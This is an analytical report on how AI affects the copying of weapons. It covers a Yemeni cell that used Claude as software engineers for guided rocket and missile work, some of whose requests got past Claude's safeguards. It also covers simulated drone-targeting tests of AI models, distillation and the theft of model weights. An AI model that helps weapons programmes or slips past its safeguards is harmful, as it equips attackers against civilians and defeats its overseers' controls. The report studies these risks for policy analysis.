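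Mythos Preview also estimated where ordinary outdoor photographs were taken, with a median error of 37 kilometres. The median error for the best human players of a similar guessing game was 151 kilometres, though they saw different pictures. A published photograph of a test site could therefore unintentionally reveal roughly where the site is.

### The weapons cell in Yemen

A follower can also redevelop a weapon without having a copy of it or its plans. The clearest case with AI is the cell in northern Yemen that Anthropic calls GTG-87001. It had three programmes, all for kinds of weapon that other countries had already fielded: a guided rocket that could home in on its target, a multi-stage ballistic missile meant to fly more than 2,000 kilometres, and a family of missiles that included a hypersonic glide vehicle, which manoeuvres at more than five times the speed of sound.

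Anthropic says the cell used Claude "in place of human software engineers". Claude adapted a freely available autopilot, wrote software to steer and stabilise the rocket, and ran flight simulations. The members directed their copies of Claude much as a lead engineer directs a small team. Claude's safeguards blocked many, but not all, of their requests.

Only the rocket is known to have reached a field test, which apparently failed. Anthropic has no evidence that the cell fielded a working weapon, though it saw only part of the programme. Anthropic banned the accounts, which stopped the cell from getting more help from Claude through them, but by then the cell had built a set of simulation tools that ran offline, without Claude or commercial engineering software.

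The case is good evidence that AI can replace some scarce programmers, but much weaker evidence that it can replace the rest of a weapons team. Like the other weapons developers Anthropic caught, the cell's members already knew their hardware, and they could divide up the work and run a test. Anthropic doesn't estimate how long human programmers would have taken, so the case doesn't show how much time AI saved the cell.

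The failed test doesn't show that AI was useless either, since experienced weapons designers also have early failures. The Livermore laboratory's first two nuclear tests failed. How quickly the cell could learn from the failure is more important. Claude could look for errors in the code and the flight data, but if the cause was a loose connector or a badly made fin, someone had to find it on the rocket. Tacit knowledge would matter most in finding that kind of fault, and Anthropic doesn't report whether the cell found the cause.

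Anthropic's simulated flights suggest which parts of a weapon AI can redevelop on its own. With a clean satellite navigation signal, most of the models wrote software that brought a drone to within a metre or two of its destination. When the signal was lost mid-flight, drones running software from Opus 5, the best model, typically ended up 15 to 20 metres away, and about a third of their flights came within five metres. All the models did poorly when a false signal led the drone slowly off course, and none succeeded in the hardest setting.

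A follower using these models alone could therefore have matched an ordinary drone before it matched one with the leader's advantage, resistance to jamming. The models had only 12 practice flights and no human help, so a skilled team using them would do better. But the tests were all run in simulation, and Anthropic says that for weapons that must work reliably in battle, "nothing substitutes for testing in hardware".

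### How fast the Shahed was copied

Copies of Iran's Shahed-136 drone show how quickly others can match a simple weapon with apparently little help from AI. The drone appeared in 2021, and Russia was using it against Ukraine by autumn 2022. Russia began making its own version, the Geran-2, in 2023. Iran helped set up production, so this was more a transfer of technology than a test of reverse engineering.

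LUCAS, the American copy, is a better test because its designers reportedly worked from a recovered drone. It went from concept to combat in a little over two years, including about 18 months of development.

If AI had halved the development time, the first squadron could have been ready around March 2025 instead of December, which would have cut the lag from about four years to a little over three. The United States could have saved more time by starting in autumn 2022, after the war in Ukraine had shown what the drone could do.

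In the American case, a country with a strong industry copied a weaker country's design. SpektreWorks could draw on American suppliers, engineers and test ranges, and it didn't have to reproduce every Iranian part. A poorer imitator with the same wreck and better AI might take longer.

### What objects do not reveal

A finished part contains only some of the information needed to make another. For example, makers use heat treatment, the controlled heating and cooling of metal, to make parts harder or tougher. Two parts with the same chemistry can differ greatly in strength because one cooled faster. A laboratory can examine the metal's grain to narrow down which treatment was used, but different treatments can leave similar grain, so the copier has to make trial parts and break them to test their strength.

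Tolerances are hidden for a different reason, which is that a single part doesn't show how much variation its designer allowed. If a captured shaft is 10.03 millimetres thick, its designer may have wanted exactly that, or may have wanted 10 millimetres and accepted small errors. Measuring a hundred shafts would largely answer the question. An enemy can therefore learn more about tolerances from cheap drones that come down in their thousands than from a stealth aircraft it recovers once.

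Captured weapons, however many there are, don't reveal a factory's *yield*, the share of parts that pass inspection, because the captured parts are probably all ones that passed. Suppose the leader's factory gets 90 good sensors from every 100 it makes, while the follower's gets 30. The follower has to make three times as many sensors to build the same number of drones, even if its good sensors are identical to the leader's.

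Assembly skill leaves even fewer traces in the finished weapon. A worker may know which bolt to tighten first or how a joint should feel when it fits, but the weapon looks the same whether assembly took an hour or a week of corrections. China could take apart any of the Russian fighter engines it had bought, but its engineers still met faults in their own engines that they could not explain.

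## Whether followers get AI as good as the leader's

If both sides have equally good AI, both can work faster, and the lead changes only if AI speeds up copying and invention by different amounts. If the leader has better AI, it may pull further ahead in weapons, because it can finish its next design while the follower's engineers are still doing much of the work by hand.

A follower that gets the same AI a little later than the leader is delayed by less time than it waited. Suppose two countries each have four years of design work to do, and AI doubles their speed. The leader finishes in 24 months. A follower that gets the AI three months later does three months of work at the old speed and the remaining 45 months of work in 22.5 months, so it finishes about six weeks after the leader. The follower falls much further behind if its AI can't do part of the job at all. For example, if only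 the leader's AI can write software that keeps a drone on course under jamming, the follower has to write it by hand or wait for better AI.

A follower can download an open-weight model, use the leader's AI services, train its own model on the outputs of the leader's model, or steal the leader's model. The best open-weight model comes from China, so how far open-weight models lag behind the leader's also shows roughly how far Chinese laboratories trail.

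### How far open-weight models trail

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared models using an index that puts their test scores on a common scale. For each open-weight model, Raschka found the first day when a publicly available closed model had scored as high. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

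Most estimates of the delay are longer in cybersecurity. Lee and Barry (2026) found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the best closed models of six to seven months before. In July, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, had put the delay at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

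Timing may explain part of the difference between Raschka's three months and Lee and Barry's six or seven. Lee and Barry published on 16 October, before Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November. On the day of that release, the delay on Raschka's index was only 64 days. It then grew by a day each day because no better open-weight model came out.

The size of the gap also depends on the kind of test. *How far behind are open models?* compared scores on 17 benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models. Open models were four to six months behind on benchmarks with public questions, but eight to ten months behind on those with private questions. Developers can train on public questions or similar ones, which can raise a model's score more than its ability. Developing a new weapon is more like a private test, since nobody has published the answers.

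AISI also found that open models lagged further behind on long tasks than on narrow ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs, which is probably closer to engineering than most benchmarks. But open models sometimes lag less in cybersecurity than they do overall. The US standards agency NIST judged GLM-5.2, an earlier Z.ai model, to be similar to a closed model from December 2025 overall and to one from February 2026 on cyber tasks.

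All these estimates start from the day a closed model became publicly available. Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If the leader's weapons engineers could use a model three months before its release, a measured delay of 93 days would mean an actual delay of about six months.

Chinese laboratories also have private models. Moonshot began selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October, 12 days before it published the weights (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*), and its own staff must have had the model sooner. Chinese engineers might therefore trail by less than the published figures. A country without an advanced laboratory has to wait for the published weights, so private models only lengthen its delay.

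### What the drone tests add

Anthropic's drone tests measure how much worse the follower's AI is at one small part of weapons work, which a delay in months doesn't show. The tests compared four Claude models with Kimi K3, the open-weight model that Moonshot released before K3.1 Pro.

Each model received a written brief and a simulated quadcopter with a camera, in an environment with wind and sensor noise. It wrote flight software, launched the drone, and got back the kind of data a human engineer would collect from a test flight. Then it revised its code and tried again. In the main test, the drone had to reach a vehicle on a road. The nine settings varied in how the vehicle moved, how visible it was and what stood around it. Each model had five trials per setting and 12 launches per trial, or 540 launches in all, and the starting positions changed every time so that no model could memorise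 a scenario.

In two more tests, the models had to drop a weight on a target in one and fly a route with unreliable satellite navigation in the other. For the weight-dropping test, the table gives the share of flights whose median miss was within five metres.

| Simulated task | Opus 5 | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 | Kimi K3 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit a parked, highly visible vehicle | 80% | 70% | 53% | 15% | 5% |
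| Hit a vehicle moving at road speed | 47% | 20% | 17% | 1.6% | 0% |
| Hit the vehicle, all nine settings | 20% | 13% | 10% | 1.6% | 0.7% |
| Drop a weight on a fixed bullseye | Nearly all | 92% | Nearly all | 83% | 92% |
| Drop it on a slowly moving target | 76% | 77% | 69% | 53% | Under half |
| Drop it on a weaving target in gusts | 28% | 4% | 7% | Almost none | Almost none |
| Distance from destination after losing the satellite signal | 15–20 m | Just under 30 m | Just under 30 m | Over 100 m | Over 100 m |

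On the fixed bullseye, Kimi K3 was close to Opus 5, with a typical miss of 0.4 metres against 0.2 to 0.3 for Opus 5. The gap was much wider in the main test, where Opus 5 hit the vehicle about 12 times as often. Kimi K3 hit the parked vehicle in nine of 60 launches (15 per cent), and those were about all the hits it had in the whole test.

Kimi K3 also did much worse in cybersecurity than its general delay would suggest. It was 95 days behind at release by Raschka's method. British and American government institutes tested it for NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One test measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a complete attack. Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026) gives Kimi K3's overall score as 32.2 per cent and the top American models' average as 76.2 per cent.

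A model about three months behind the leader's can therefore do far worse on hard tasks, but the difference is smaller on some tasks. When Anthropic had models work out where people lived from a week of their posts, Kimi K3's median error was 26 kilometres and the best Claude model's was 20. Kimi K3 also did about as well as Opus 5 at sorting people into categories of interest.

The drone scores probably exaggerate the difference between two expert teams using different models. A model scored well only if it found a working solution early, so models that might have succeeded with more launches scored poorly. Anthropic also says a human partner could have helped fix most of the mistakes that held the weaker models back. The choice of model matters more for a group that uses AI in place of programmers, as the cell in Yemen did.

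Anthropic designed the tests and was comparing its own products with a competitor's, so an independent repeat would be useful. The simulated camera was also much simpler than a real one, and the models received the target's position in the first picture. Kimi K3.1 Pro has since replaced K3 as the best open-weight model, so a follower can now expect better than 1.6 per cent.

A model that trails the leader's can also be good enough. Kimi K3 flew its route competently as long as the satellite signal was accurate, which would be enough for a simple drone over undefended ground. In a test that Epoch AI published in October, GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, using security fixes that hadn't yet reached users. Whether a follower's AI can do the job is a more useful measure of what the follower can do than how many months its AI trails.

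### Using the leader's own services

The follower's engineers can avoid the delay by using the leader's commercial AI. The Russian, Chinese and Yemeni weapons developers whom Anthropic caught were all doing this, with Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no misuse of its Fable and Mythos classes, apart from one case of distillation.

Opus 5 beat both Mythos models in the main drone test, so weapons developers who can't get a company's most restricted models may still be able to get the one that suits their work best.

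A commercial service has serious drawbacks for a weapons programme, because its developer can ban the engineers halfway through a project and a state won't want to send it classified data. After finding these cases, Anthropic added filters to detect and block requests for weapons development. It expects the filters to be imperfect because the same engineering has civilian uses. A careful follower would probably use the leader's service for work that looks harmless, such as general programming, and an open-weight model on its own computers for the rest.

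### Distillation

Distillation gives the follower a model of its own that nobody else can switch off. A developer sends a very large number of questions and tasks to a strong model, records the answers, and trains a weaker model to give similar ones. The weaker model learns from worked solutions, so its developer can skip some of the expensive trial and error behind them. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. The dispute is about companies that do it with a competitor's model in violation of its terms.

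Some campaigns have been very large. Anthropic attributes over 151 million exchanges to Alibaba, the Chinese technology company. A person asking one question a minute, day and night, would need about 287 years to ask that many.

OpenAI and Anthropic both said early in 2026 that Chinese firms including DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had distilled their models on a large scale, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The White House made the same accusation in April. Uren (2026) doubted in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* that the government's plan to stop the practice would worry China's laboratories.

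In September the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI issued a formal warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and alleges that they extracted billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from American models, starting by late 2024. The agencies think the Chinese government probably knew. They call distillation the core of these companies' strategy and say it gives the companies "significantly shorter AI development timelines", but their summary doesn't give the time saved in months.

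Moonshot disputes this account of its success. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026), a Chinese commentary, reports that a company representative credited Kimi K3's improvement mainly to Moonshot's own model architecture, not to distillation. It adds that Kimi K3.1 Pro improved further even though Anthropic had by then strengthened its defences against distillation.

Neither point rules out distillation. A company can invent a better architecture and still train it on answers from another company's model, and K3.1 Pro may have learned from answers that Moonshot collected before the defences improved. But if distillation were the main reason Chinese models keep up, stronger defences should make them fall further behind. On Raschka's index, the delay at release shrank instead, from 95 days for Kimi K3 to 64 for K3.1 Pro, though two releases are too few to settle the question.

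Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said in April that distillation lets foreign companies release models that "appear to match" American ones, Axios reported. This narrower claim may matter more for weapons. A model trained on another's answers might do well on the kinds of questions its developer thought to ask, and worse on unfamiliar ones. That could explain Kimi K3's results in the drone tests, but so could a shortage of computing power or training. Researchers could check by distilling a model themselves and comparing how much worse it does than the original on familiar and unfamiliar engineering tasks.

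### Stealing the weights

Someone who steals a model's weights, its trained parameters, gets everything the model can do, including abilities that distillation would miss. They might also get a model the laboratory hasn't released. A trillion parameters stored at one byte each take up about a terabyte, a fiftieth of the Pentagon data that China's hackers accessed between 2007 and 2011.

Stolen weights take much less work to use than stolen blueprints. Training has already stored the model's skill in the weights, so a competent team with enough computers could soon run the model. But the thief doesn't get the data, methods or experienced staff behind the next model. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 overtook Fable 5.1 within about three months, so a stolen model wouldn't match the leader's best for long.

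The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, has set out five security levels for model weights, each defined by the attackers it should be able to stop.

| Level | Attackers it should probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and disloyal insiders |
| 4 | Most operations by the states with the best hackers |
| 5 | Those states' highest-priority operations |

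On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were at or just below level 3. Reuters said in a story carried by The Jerusalem Post that it could not verify the report and that neither company immediately responded to its questions. If the report is right, the two laboratories can expect to stop most criminals but not a determined effort by a state like China or Russia.

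The rating describes how hard a theft would be, not whether one has happened. The public might not find out about a theft, because the thief would have every reason to run the model secretly. Former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July that American agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*).

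A follower that stole the leader's AI could catch up overnight. A leader that relies on a lead of three or six months in AI therefore depends on its laboratories' security as much as on their research.

### Computing power

A follower can copy a model in hours, but must buy, rent or make the chips to run it. About 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The amount of new computing power doubles every nine months, so a country that stopped adding chips would soon have a much smaller share.

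If the United States and China had identical models and set aside the same share of their chips for weapons, the United States could run about seven AI agents for every one that China ran. Extra agents help most when a test can pick out the right answer. If each agent has a 10 per cent chance of solving a design problem, there is a 52 per cent chance that at least one of seven working independently will solve it. More chips also let the leader run more simulations and train its next model sooner.

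A single weapons project may not need much computing power. Writing the software for a small drone takes a tiny part of what either country has, and the hardware needed to match a given level of AI gets cheaper. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best AI from a year earlier or less. A chip shortage would hurt a follower more if weapons work came to need thousands of AI agents, or if the follower wanted to train better models than anyone had released.

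Anthropic argues that democracies should protect their advantage in chips and chipmaking equipment to slow the progress of authoritarian AI. The company competes with Chinese laboratories, so it would also gain commercially. So far the advantage hasn't steadily widened closed models' lead over open ones. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* estimates that open models have been 6 to 18 months behind throughout their history, a longer delay than most recent measurements show. It calls the stability of that delay remarkable because open models' developers have far smaller budgets.

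Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed laboratories may yet benefit from their size by training their models directly on feedback from their many users. Developers whose models run on other people's computers would struggle to collect that feedback. Distillation may have made up for some of the followers' shortage of chips, since copying an answer takes much less computing than discovering it. If so, blocking distillation would make the leader's advantage in computing power matter more than it has so far.

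## From a copied design to a fielded force

A follower with a complete design and excellent AI still needs materials, machines and workers to make the weapon in quantity, people who can use it, and the money to pay for it all. The war in Ukraine, where each side copies the other's drones, is the best evidence of how long these steps take. AI has so far done little to shorten them.

### How fast Ukraine copied Russian drones

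A fibre-optic drone unrolls a thin glass cable behind it as it flies. Its pilot steers through the cable, so there is no radio signal to jam. Engineers in both countries showed prototypes in 2023, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *A weapon entirely immune to jamming* (2025). A Ukrainian company had offered to develop one at the start of that year, but the army didn't want it. Ordinary drones still reached their targets, and a spool of cable with its signal chip cost up to $2,500, which seemed too much for a drone that flies once.

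Russia went ahead with fiber-optic drones, first using them in spring 2024, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank. *As Russia’s fiber optic drones flood the battlefield* (Kyiv Independent, 2025) dates their first large-scale use to August 2024 in Kursk, the Russian region that Ukraine had just invaded. Ukrainian forces brought down one of the drones there by September.

By January 2025 more than 25 Ukrainian teams were working on their own versions of the fibre-optic drone, but the defence ministry had not yet signed a contract. In March a Ukrainian commander estimated that one drone unit in ten was using them effectively. As late as July, a captain in Pokrovsk told The Moscow Times (2025) that Ukraine's only fibre-optic drones came from the units' own workshops. *Fiber-optic drones have emerged as critical kit for both Russia and Ukraine* (Sutea, 2026) places the turning point in mid-2025,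 when Ukrainian production surged. Ukraine approved more than 80 designs within months.

Ukraine made a more direct copy of the Molniya, a cheap Russian attack drone shaped like a small aeroplane. The Molniya appeared in 2024, according to the Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media. A volunteer group announced a Ukrainian version, the Blyskavka, on 5 August 2025 (Overell, 2025, *Ukrainian engineers unveil Blyskavka drone after reverse-engineering Russian Molniya*). Engineers had studied a captured Molniya, corrected its faults and fitted Ukrainian electronics. By late January 2026, more than 60 units were using the copy, which cost about $820 (Levytska, 2026, *Ukrainian copy of Russian Molniya drone already in use by 60 units*).

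The Lancet, a more complex Russian drone that works with a separate reconnaissance aircraft, took longer to match. It had troubled Ukrainian forces since late 2022, and the Ukrainian company Deviro needed nearly two years to develop an equivalent, the Bulava, finishing around December 2024. Miroshnychenko (2025), in *Ukraine completes development of domestic equivalent of Russian Lancet drone*, attributes the delay to the complexity of such drones.

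| Russian weapon | First used | Ukrainian version | Wide Ukrainian use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fibre-optic drone | Spring 2024, at scale from August | Prototypes in 2023 | From mid-2025 |
| Molniya | 2024 | August 2025 | By January 2026 |
| Lancet | A major problem from late 2022 | About December 2024 | Not by February 2025 |

Ukraine took about a year to follow Russia into large-scale production of fibre-optic drones, even though it had prototypes before Russia first used the weapon. A faster design tool would have saved almost none of that year. *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that fibre-optic drones made up 70 per cent of the drones Ukraine's National Guard used by September 2026, up from about a fifth. The figure covers only one service, so the army as a whole may have changed more slowly.

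### What AI contributed

Published accounts of these copies credit captured drones, commercial parts and engineers who worked closely with soldiers. They don't mention AI design tools, though some engineers may have used AI to write code without anyone reporting it.

Commercial parts made the fibre-optic drone affordable. By January 2025 a spool of fibre cost $500, because Chinese factories had expanded after receiving large orders from Russia. Ukrainian companies bought from the same factories, so Russia's orders also made the drone cheaper for Ukraine to copy. Ukraine wanted to copy the drone because Russian jamming was stopping more and more of its ordinary drones, and its troops in Kursk were losing supply trucks to fibre-optic drones, which they could not jam.

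AI was the main alternative to the cable. In early 2024, most engineers expected to beat jamming with machine vision, software that recognises a target and steers the drone over the last few hundred metres. Ukraine announced a state tender for such drones that summer. "Machine vision isn't developing as fast as we'd expected," Oleksii Babenko, who runs Vyriy Drone, told Ukrainska Pravda the following winter. Some manufacturers had sent weak software to the front, and Russian jammers along the route often cut the link before the pilot had seen a target. The cable was heavy and limited the drone's range, but it was simple enough to work.

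AI guidance has since become cheap and more useful. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, reports that a Ukrainian company sells guidance modules for $300 per drone. Steckler also cites a CSIS estimate that AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones that reach their target from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent, though the strikes remain imprecise. At the midpoints of those ranges, an army that needs 75 drones to arrive must launch 500 without AI and 100 with it. Onboard AI can therefore make up for a lack of factories, even when AI did not speed up the copying.

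### Materials, machines and money

Winding fibre onto spools takes modest equipment. Babenko calculated that 25 people with 20 machines could make 5,000 spools a month. Ukraine launches roughly 9,000 drones of all kinds a day. If every drone used a cable, 54 workshops of that size, with 1,350 workers, could wind enough spools. But at ten kilometres a spool, the workshops would need 2.7 million kilometres of glass fibre every month.

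Fibre has become the harder problem, and AI has made it worse because its data centres use huge amounts of optical fibre. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers trigger fiber optic cable shortage, squeezing Ukrainian drone operations* reported that a Ukrainian drone company was facing a tenfold price rise, while Russia had secured 37 million miles of cable. That is enough for about three million drones with 20-kilometre spools. Similarly, an American builder of unmanned ships told Steckler that it competes with data centres for engines from the same production lines.

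AI could help a factory inspect parts or plan its work, but it can't supply fibre that someone else has already bought. It can help a buyer find another seller, as the Moscow procurement manager tried to do with Claude. Both armies also depend on parts from countries that can cut them off. StateWatch, a Ukrainian think tank, reports that captured Molniyas contain mostly Chinese components, and Steckler notes that Russia gets the American processors for its smarter drones through grey-market traders.

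The cost of labour differs even more than the cost of parts. A Ukrainian drone manufacturer told Steckler that it pays its average worker $500 a month, about a tenth of what a comparable American worker earns. American companies also can't use Chinese components in weapons, and one company said this made building drones in the United States "literally 100 times more expensive".

Quality control matters less for a drone that costs $820 than for a missile. Ukraine has cut its testing and approval of unmanned systems from one or two years to as little as two weeks. "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it," a soldier told Steckler. An army can't treat an expensive weapon this way. The manufacturer of THAAD, an American missile-defence system, blamed rushed development and poor quality control for years of failed tests. The United States signed the contract in 1992 and fielded the first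 system in 2008.

Design is also a small part of the cost of most weapons that armies buy in bulk. Deviro spent millions of dollars developing the Bulava and expected each one to cost tens of thousands. Suppose development cost $3 million and each drone costs $30,000. A thousand drones would then cost $33 million, and AI that made the design work free would save 9 per cent. Budgets can also be tight. According to Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Engineers Replicate Russian Molniya Kamikaze Drone*, the volunteers were trying to raise $300,000 for a first batch of 350 Blyskavkas. In 2026 UNITED24 Media reported that Ukraine was shooting down up to 24,000 Molniyas a month. At that rate, 350 drones would replace less than half a day's losses.

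### Pilots and tactics

Soldiers in Ukraine told Steckler that a new drone pilot needs about three months to become even minimally effective. One analyst he cites thinks at least 80 per cent of a mission's success depends on the pilot. Ukraine trained more than 50,000 pilots in 2025 and was still recruiting, although its drones had more automatic functions than ever.

Experienced pilots had to learn again when the drone changed. In spring 2025, a team commander in one of Ukraine's best drone regiments told The Kyiv Independent that his team hadn't "completely figured out" the fibre-optic drones it had first received in late winter. The drones came from several manufacturers, and the team had no simple routine for using them. Eighty approved designs give engineers many chances to find a good one, but units then have to store more kinds of spare parts and learn to use more types of drone.

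Ukraine's American-made F-16 fighters show how long this stage can take even when a country doesn't have to design or build the weapon. The United States agreed to the transfer in May 2023, and top Ukrainian pilots began training soon afterwards. The first jets arrived 15 months later, and Ukraine needed several more months, with crashes linked to pilot error, before it could fly them consistently. Some of the delay came from the donors, but a country that copied such a jet perfectly would still have to train its pilots and mechanics.

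Skill also spreads when people move. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) concludes that human skill has spread from war zones so far, rather than knowledge of AI. It cites a report that people linked to Latin American drug cartels had joined Ukraine's International Legion to learn to fly attack drones. Better AI could make such training less important if it let an unskilled user hit a target reliably.

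A force then has to work out where the weapon does most damage. In Kursk, Ukraine's troops depended on one supply route, and Russian pilots used fibre-optic drones to watch it and destroy the vehicles on it. Sutea reports that Ukraine lost 25 per cent more vehicles there than Russia did, a ratio without precedent in the war. ISW's *Russian Drone Innovations are Likely Achieving Effects of Battlefield Air Interdiction* (2025) attributes Russian advances to a combination of drone tactics and technical changes. A follower that copied only the drone would lack the tactics, but these were easy to see, and Ukraine could learn them from the attacks on its own trucks.

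### Which states can adopt a new weapon

Horowitz's *adoption-capacity theory* explains why some armed forces take up an innovation and others don't. According to *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, how fast an innovation spreads depends on how much money and organisational change it requires. The money required depends on the price of each unit and whether the technology is commercial or purely military. Organisational change is harder if the innovation disrupts what a force sees as its main task, or threatens the standing of its elite, such as the fighter pilots in an air force.

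A weapon can be easy to afford and hard to accept, or the reverse:

| | Cheap attack drone | Stealth fighter |
|---|---|---|
| Price of one | About $820 for a Blyskavka | Over $100 million |
| Technology | Mostly commercial | Mostly military |
| Organisational change | Large: new units, new tactics, less prestige for pilots and tank crews | Small for an air force that already flies fighters |
| Likely adopters | Armies at war, poorer states, armed groups | Rich states with an advanced industry |
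| What AI could change | Less need for skilled pilots | Lower design costs, but the factories still cost billions |

On this theory, AI that makes design cheaper should help a follower most when money is the main obstacle and design is much of the cost. It should help much less when generals don't want the weapon. Ukraine's fibre-optic drones faced both obstacles at first. Spools of fibre were expensive, and a defence analyst told Steckler that leaders at the highest levels had resisted the drones because they seemed low-tech. Both obstacles shrank in the same months, as prices fell and Russian attacks increased, so we can't tell from this case which mattered more.

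Ding and Dafoe think this kind of theory suits single weapons but misses how AI will change armies. Like electricity or the computer, AI is a *general-purpose technology*, which keeps improving, has uses almost everywhere, and depends on changes in other technologies. Ding and Dafoe expect AI to spread through armies as slowly as electricity did, and to have part of its effect indirectly, by making civilian factories more productive.

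Factories were slow to benefit from electricity. Owners who replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor gained very little. The big gains came after they had rebuilt their plants so that each machine had its own motor, which also required better machine tools. An army that adds AI to its existing routines might likewise gain very little. A broad industrial base helps because every military use of the technology draws on it, and a wide supply of ordinary engineers matters more here than a few brilliant ones.

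The two theories make different predictions about a poor follower. Adoption-capacity theory implies that it can field a cheap drone as soon as it has the money and the will. Ding and Dafoe's argument implies that it will fall behind again with each new use of AI. The copying in Ukraine took from months to a year or two, which fits the first prediction, but one type of drone is too narrow a case to test the second. Ukraine and Russia could also buy from China's electronics industry, the broadest in the world, and these purchases substituted for an industrial base of their own until fibre ran short.

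### Why the United States has been slow

A leader can also be slow to field what it has invented. Steckler, a former US Army aviation officer, drew on his own service and on interviews with officials, soldiers and companies to explain why AI spreads slowly through the American military. He used autonomous drones as his example and found eight kinds of barrier:

1. unsolved technical problems
2. a culture that resists change
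3. bureaucracy
4. politics
5. weak industry
6. testing requirements
7. the difficulty of fitting new systems into existing units
8. the time that people need to approve missions

In Iraq in 2006, the US Army paired drones with Apache attack helicopters, and the brigade's commander said that this raised mission success from 80 per cent to as much as 95 per cent. From 2014 the Army tried to make such pairing routine, using a drone called the Shadow to assist helicopter crews. But the Shadow was slow to launch and could not fly in weather that Apaches could handle. Some units deployed without their Shadows, but the Army kept the programme until 2025.

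The Pentagon's Replicator project was supposed to deliver thousands of cheap autonomous systems by August 2025 but delivered hundreds, most of them Switchblade drones that cost about $100,000 each. Two officials who worked on it blamed bureaucracy. Replicator had no budget of its own, so the armed services that paid for it also controlled the contracts and chose the drones. It also came with no new doctrine, so units had to work out for themselves how to use what they received.

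A fibre-optic drone from a Ukrainian company and its British partner won a 2026 Pentagon competition for small drones with 99.3 points out of 100, more than ten points ahead of the runner-up. The United States has more AI computing power than any other country, but this didn't give it the best cheap drone.

Steckler's evidence consists of cases and interviews, so it doesn't show how many months each barrier adds. Some of the cases also suggest that a copy can be fielded quickly. The American copy of the Shahed was in combat less than a year after its maker won a contract. Steckler also grants that software alone is easier to adopt than drones. He expects a total war to reduce most of the barriers, but not to quickly end the need for Chinese components, which have no adequate substitutes yet.

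*Constraint Breeds Lethality* (Ruzic, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion by comparing countries. Western defence programmes typically take five to ten years from concept to deployment, while the makers of Russia's Lancet respond to complaints from the front within weeks. Ruzic argues that shortages pushed Russia towards cheap weapons and quick changes, and that this made its forces deadlier. The evidence that Russia adapts quickly is stronger than the evidence that its forces became deadlier, because the Lancet's hit rate of 77.7 per cent is Russia's own figure.

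Ruzic also thinks that other countries could adopt some of Ukraine's methods, such as having engineers work alongside combat units, but that they could not reproduce the conditions behind Ukraine's speed without a comparable war, because that speed depends on a public and a government that accept extraordinary risks to survive. If Ruzic is right, a country at peace should expect to take longer to field a copied weapon than the Ukrainian cases suggest, even with the same design and AI.

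### Whether inventors or factories win

If AI makes designs quick to copy, a state with more factories could gain more from an invention than its inventor. Ukraine has already experienced this with ordinary first-person-view drones, which pilots steer through a camera. According to The Kyiv Independent, Ukraine used them early, and then Russia copied them and increased production.

A country's lead in one type of drone depends on more than its total drone output. In July 2025, bne IntelliNews' *Russia pulling ahead of Ukraine in optical fibre drone arms race edge* described Ukraine's early lead as eroding, but quoted an observer who thought Ukraine still made more first-person-view drones than Russia. The Atlantic Council attributes Russia's advantage to its focus on mass-producing a few types, including fibre-optic drones, while hundreds of Ukrainian start-ups made many. Even then, fibre-optic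 models were only 15 to 20 per cent of Russia's first-person-view drones, according to Ukrainian officers quoted in RBC-Ukraine's *Russia's fiber-optic FPV drones on rise*. Ukraine later overtook Russia in some respects, with a model that could fly about 40 kilometres.

How long a design stays useful may decide whether the inventor or the copier gains more. Suppose an inventor makes 2,000 drones a month, and a copier with bigger factories can make 10,000 but needs six months to start. If the enemy finds an effective defence after seven months, the inventor has made 14,000 useful drones and the copier 10,000. If the design stays useful for two years, the inventor makes 48,000 and the copier 180,000.

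If AI saves the copier two of its six months, the copier makes 30,000 drones in the seven-month case, more than twice as many as the inventor. If the two sides swapped factories, saving the same two months would raise the copier's total from 2,000 to 6,000, while the inventor would make 70,000. Faster copying therefore helps a follower most when it already has the factories, materials and trained people.

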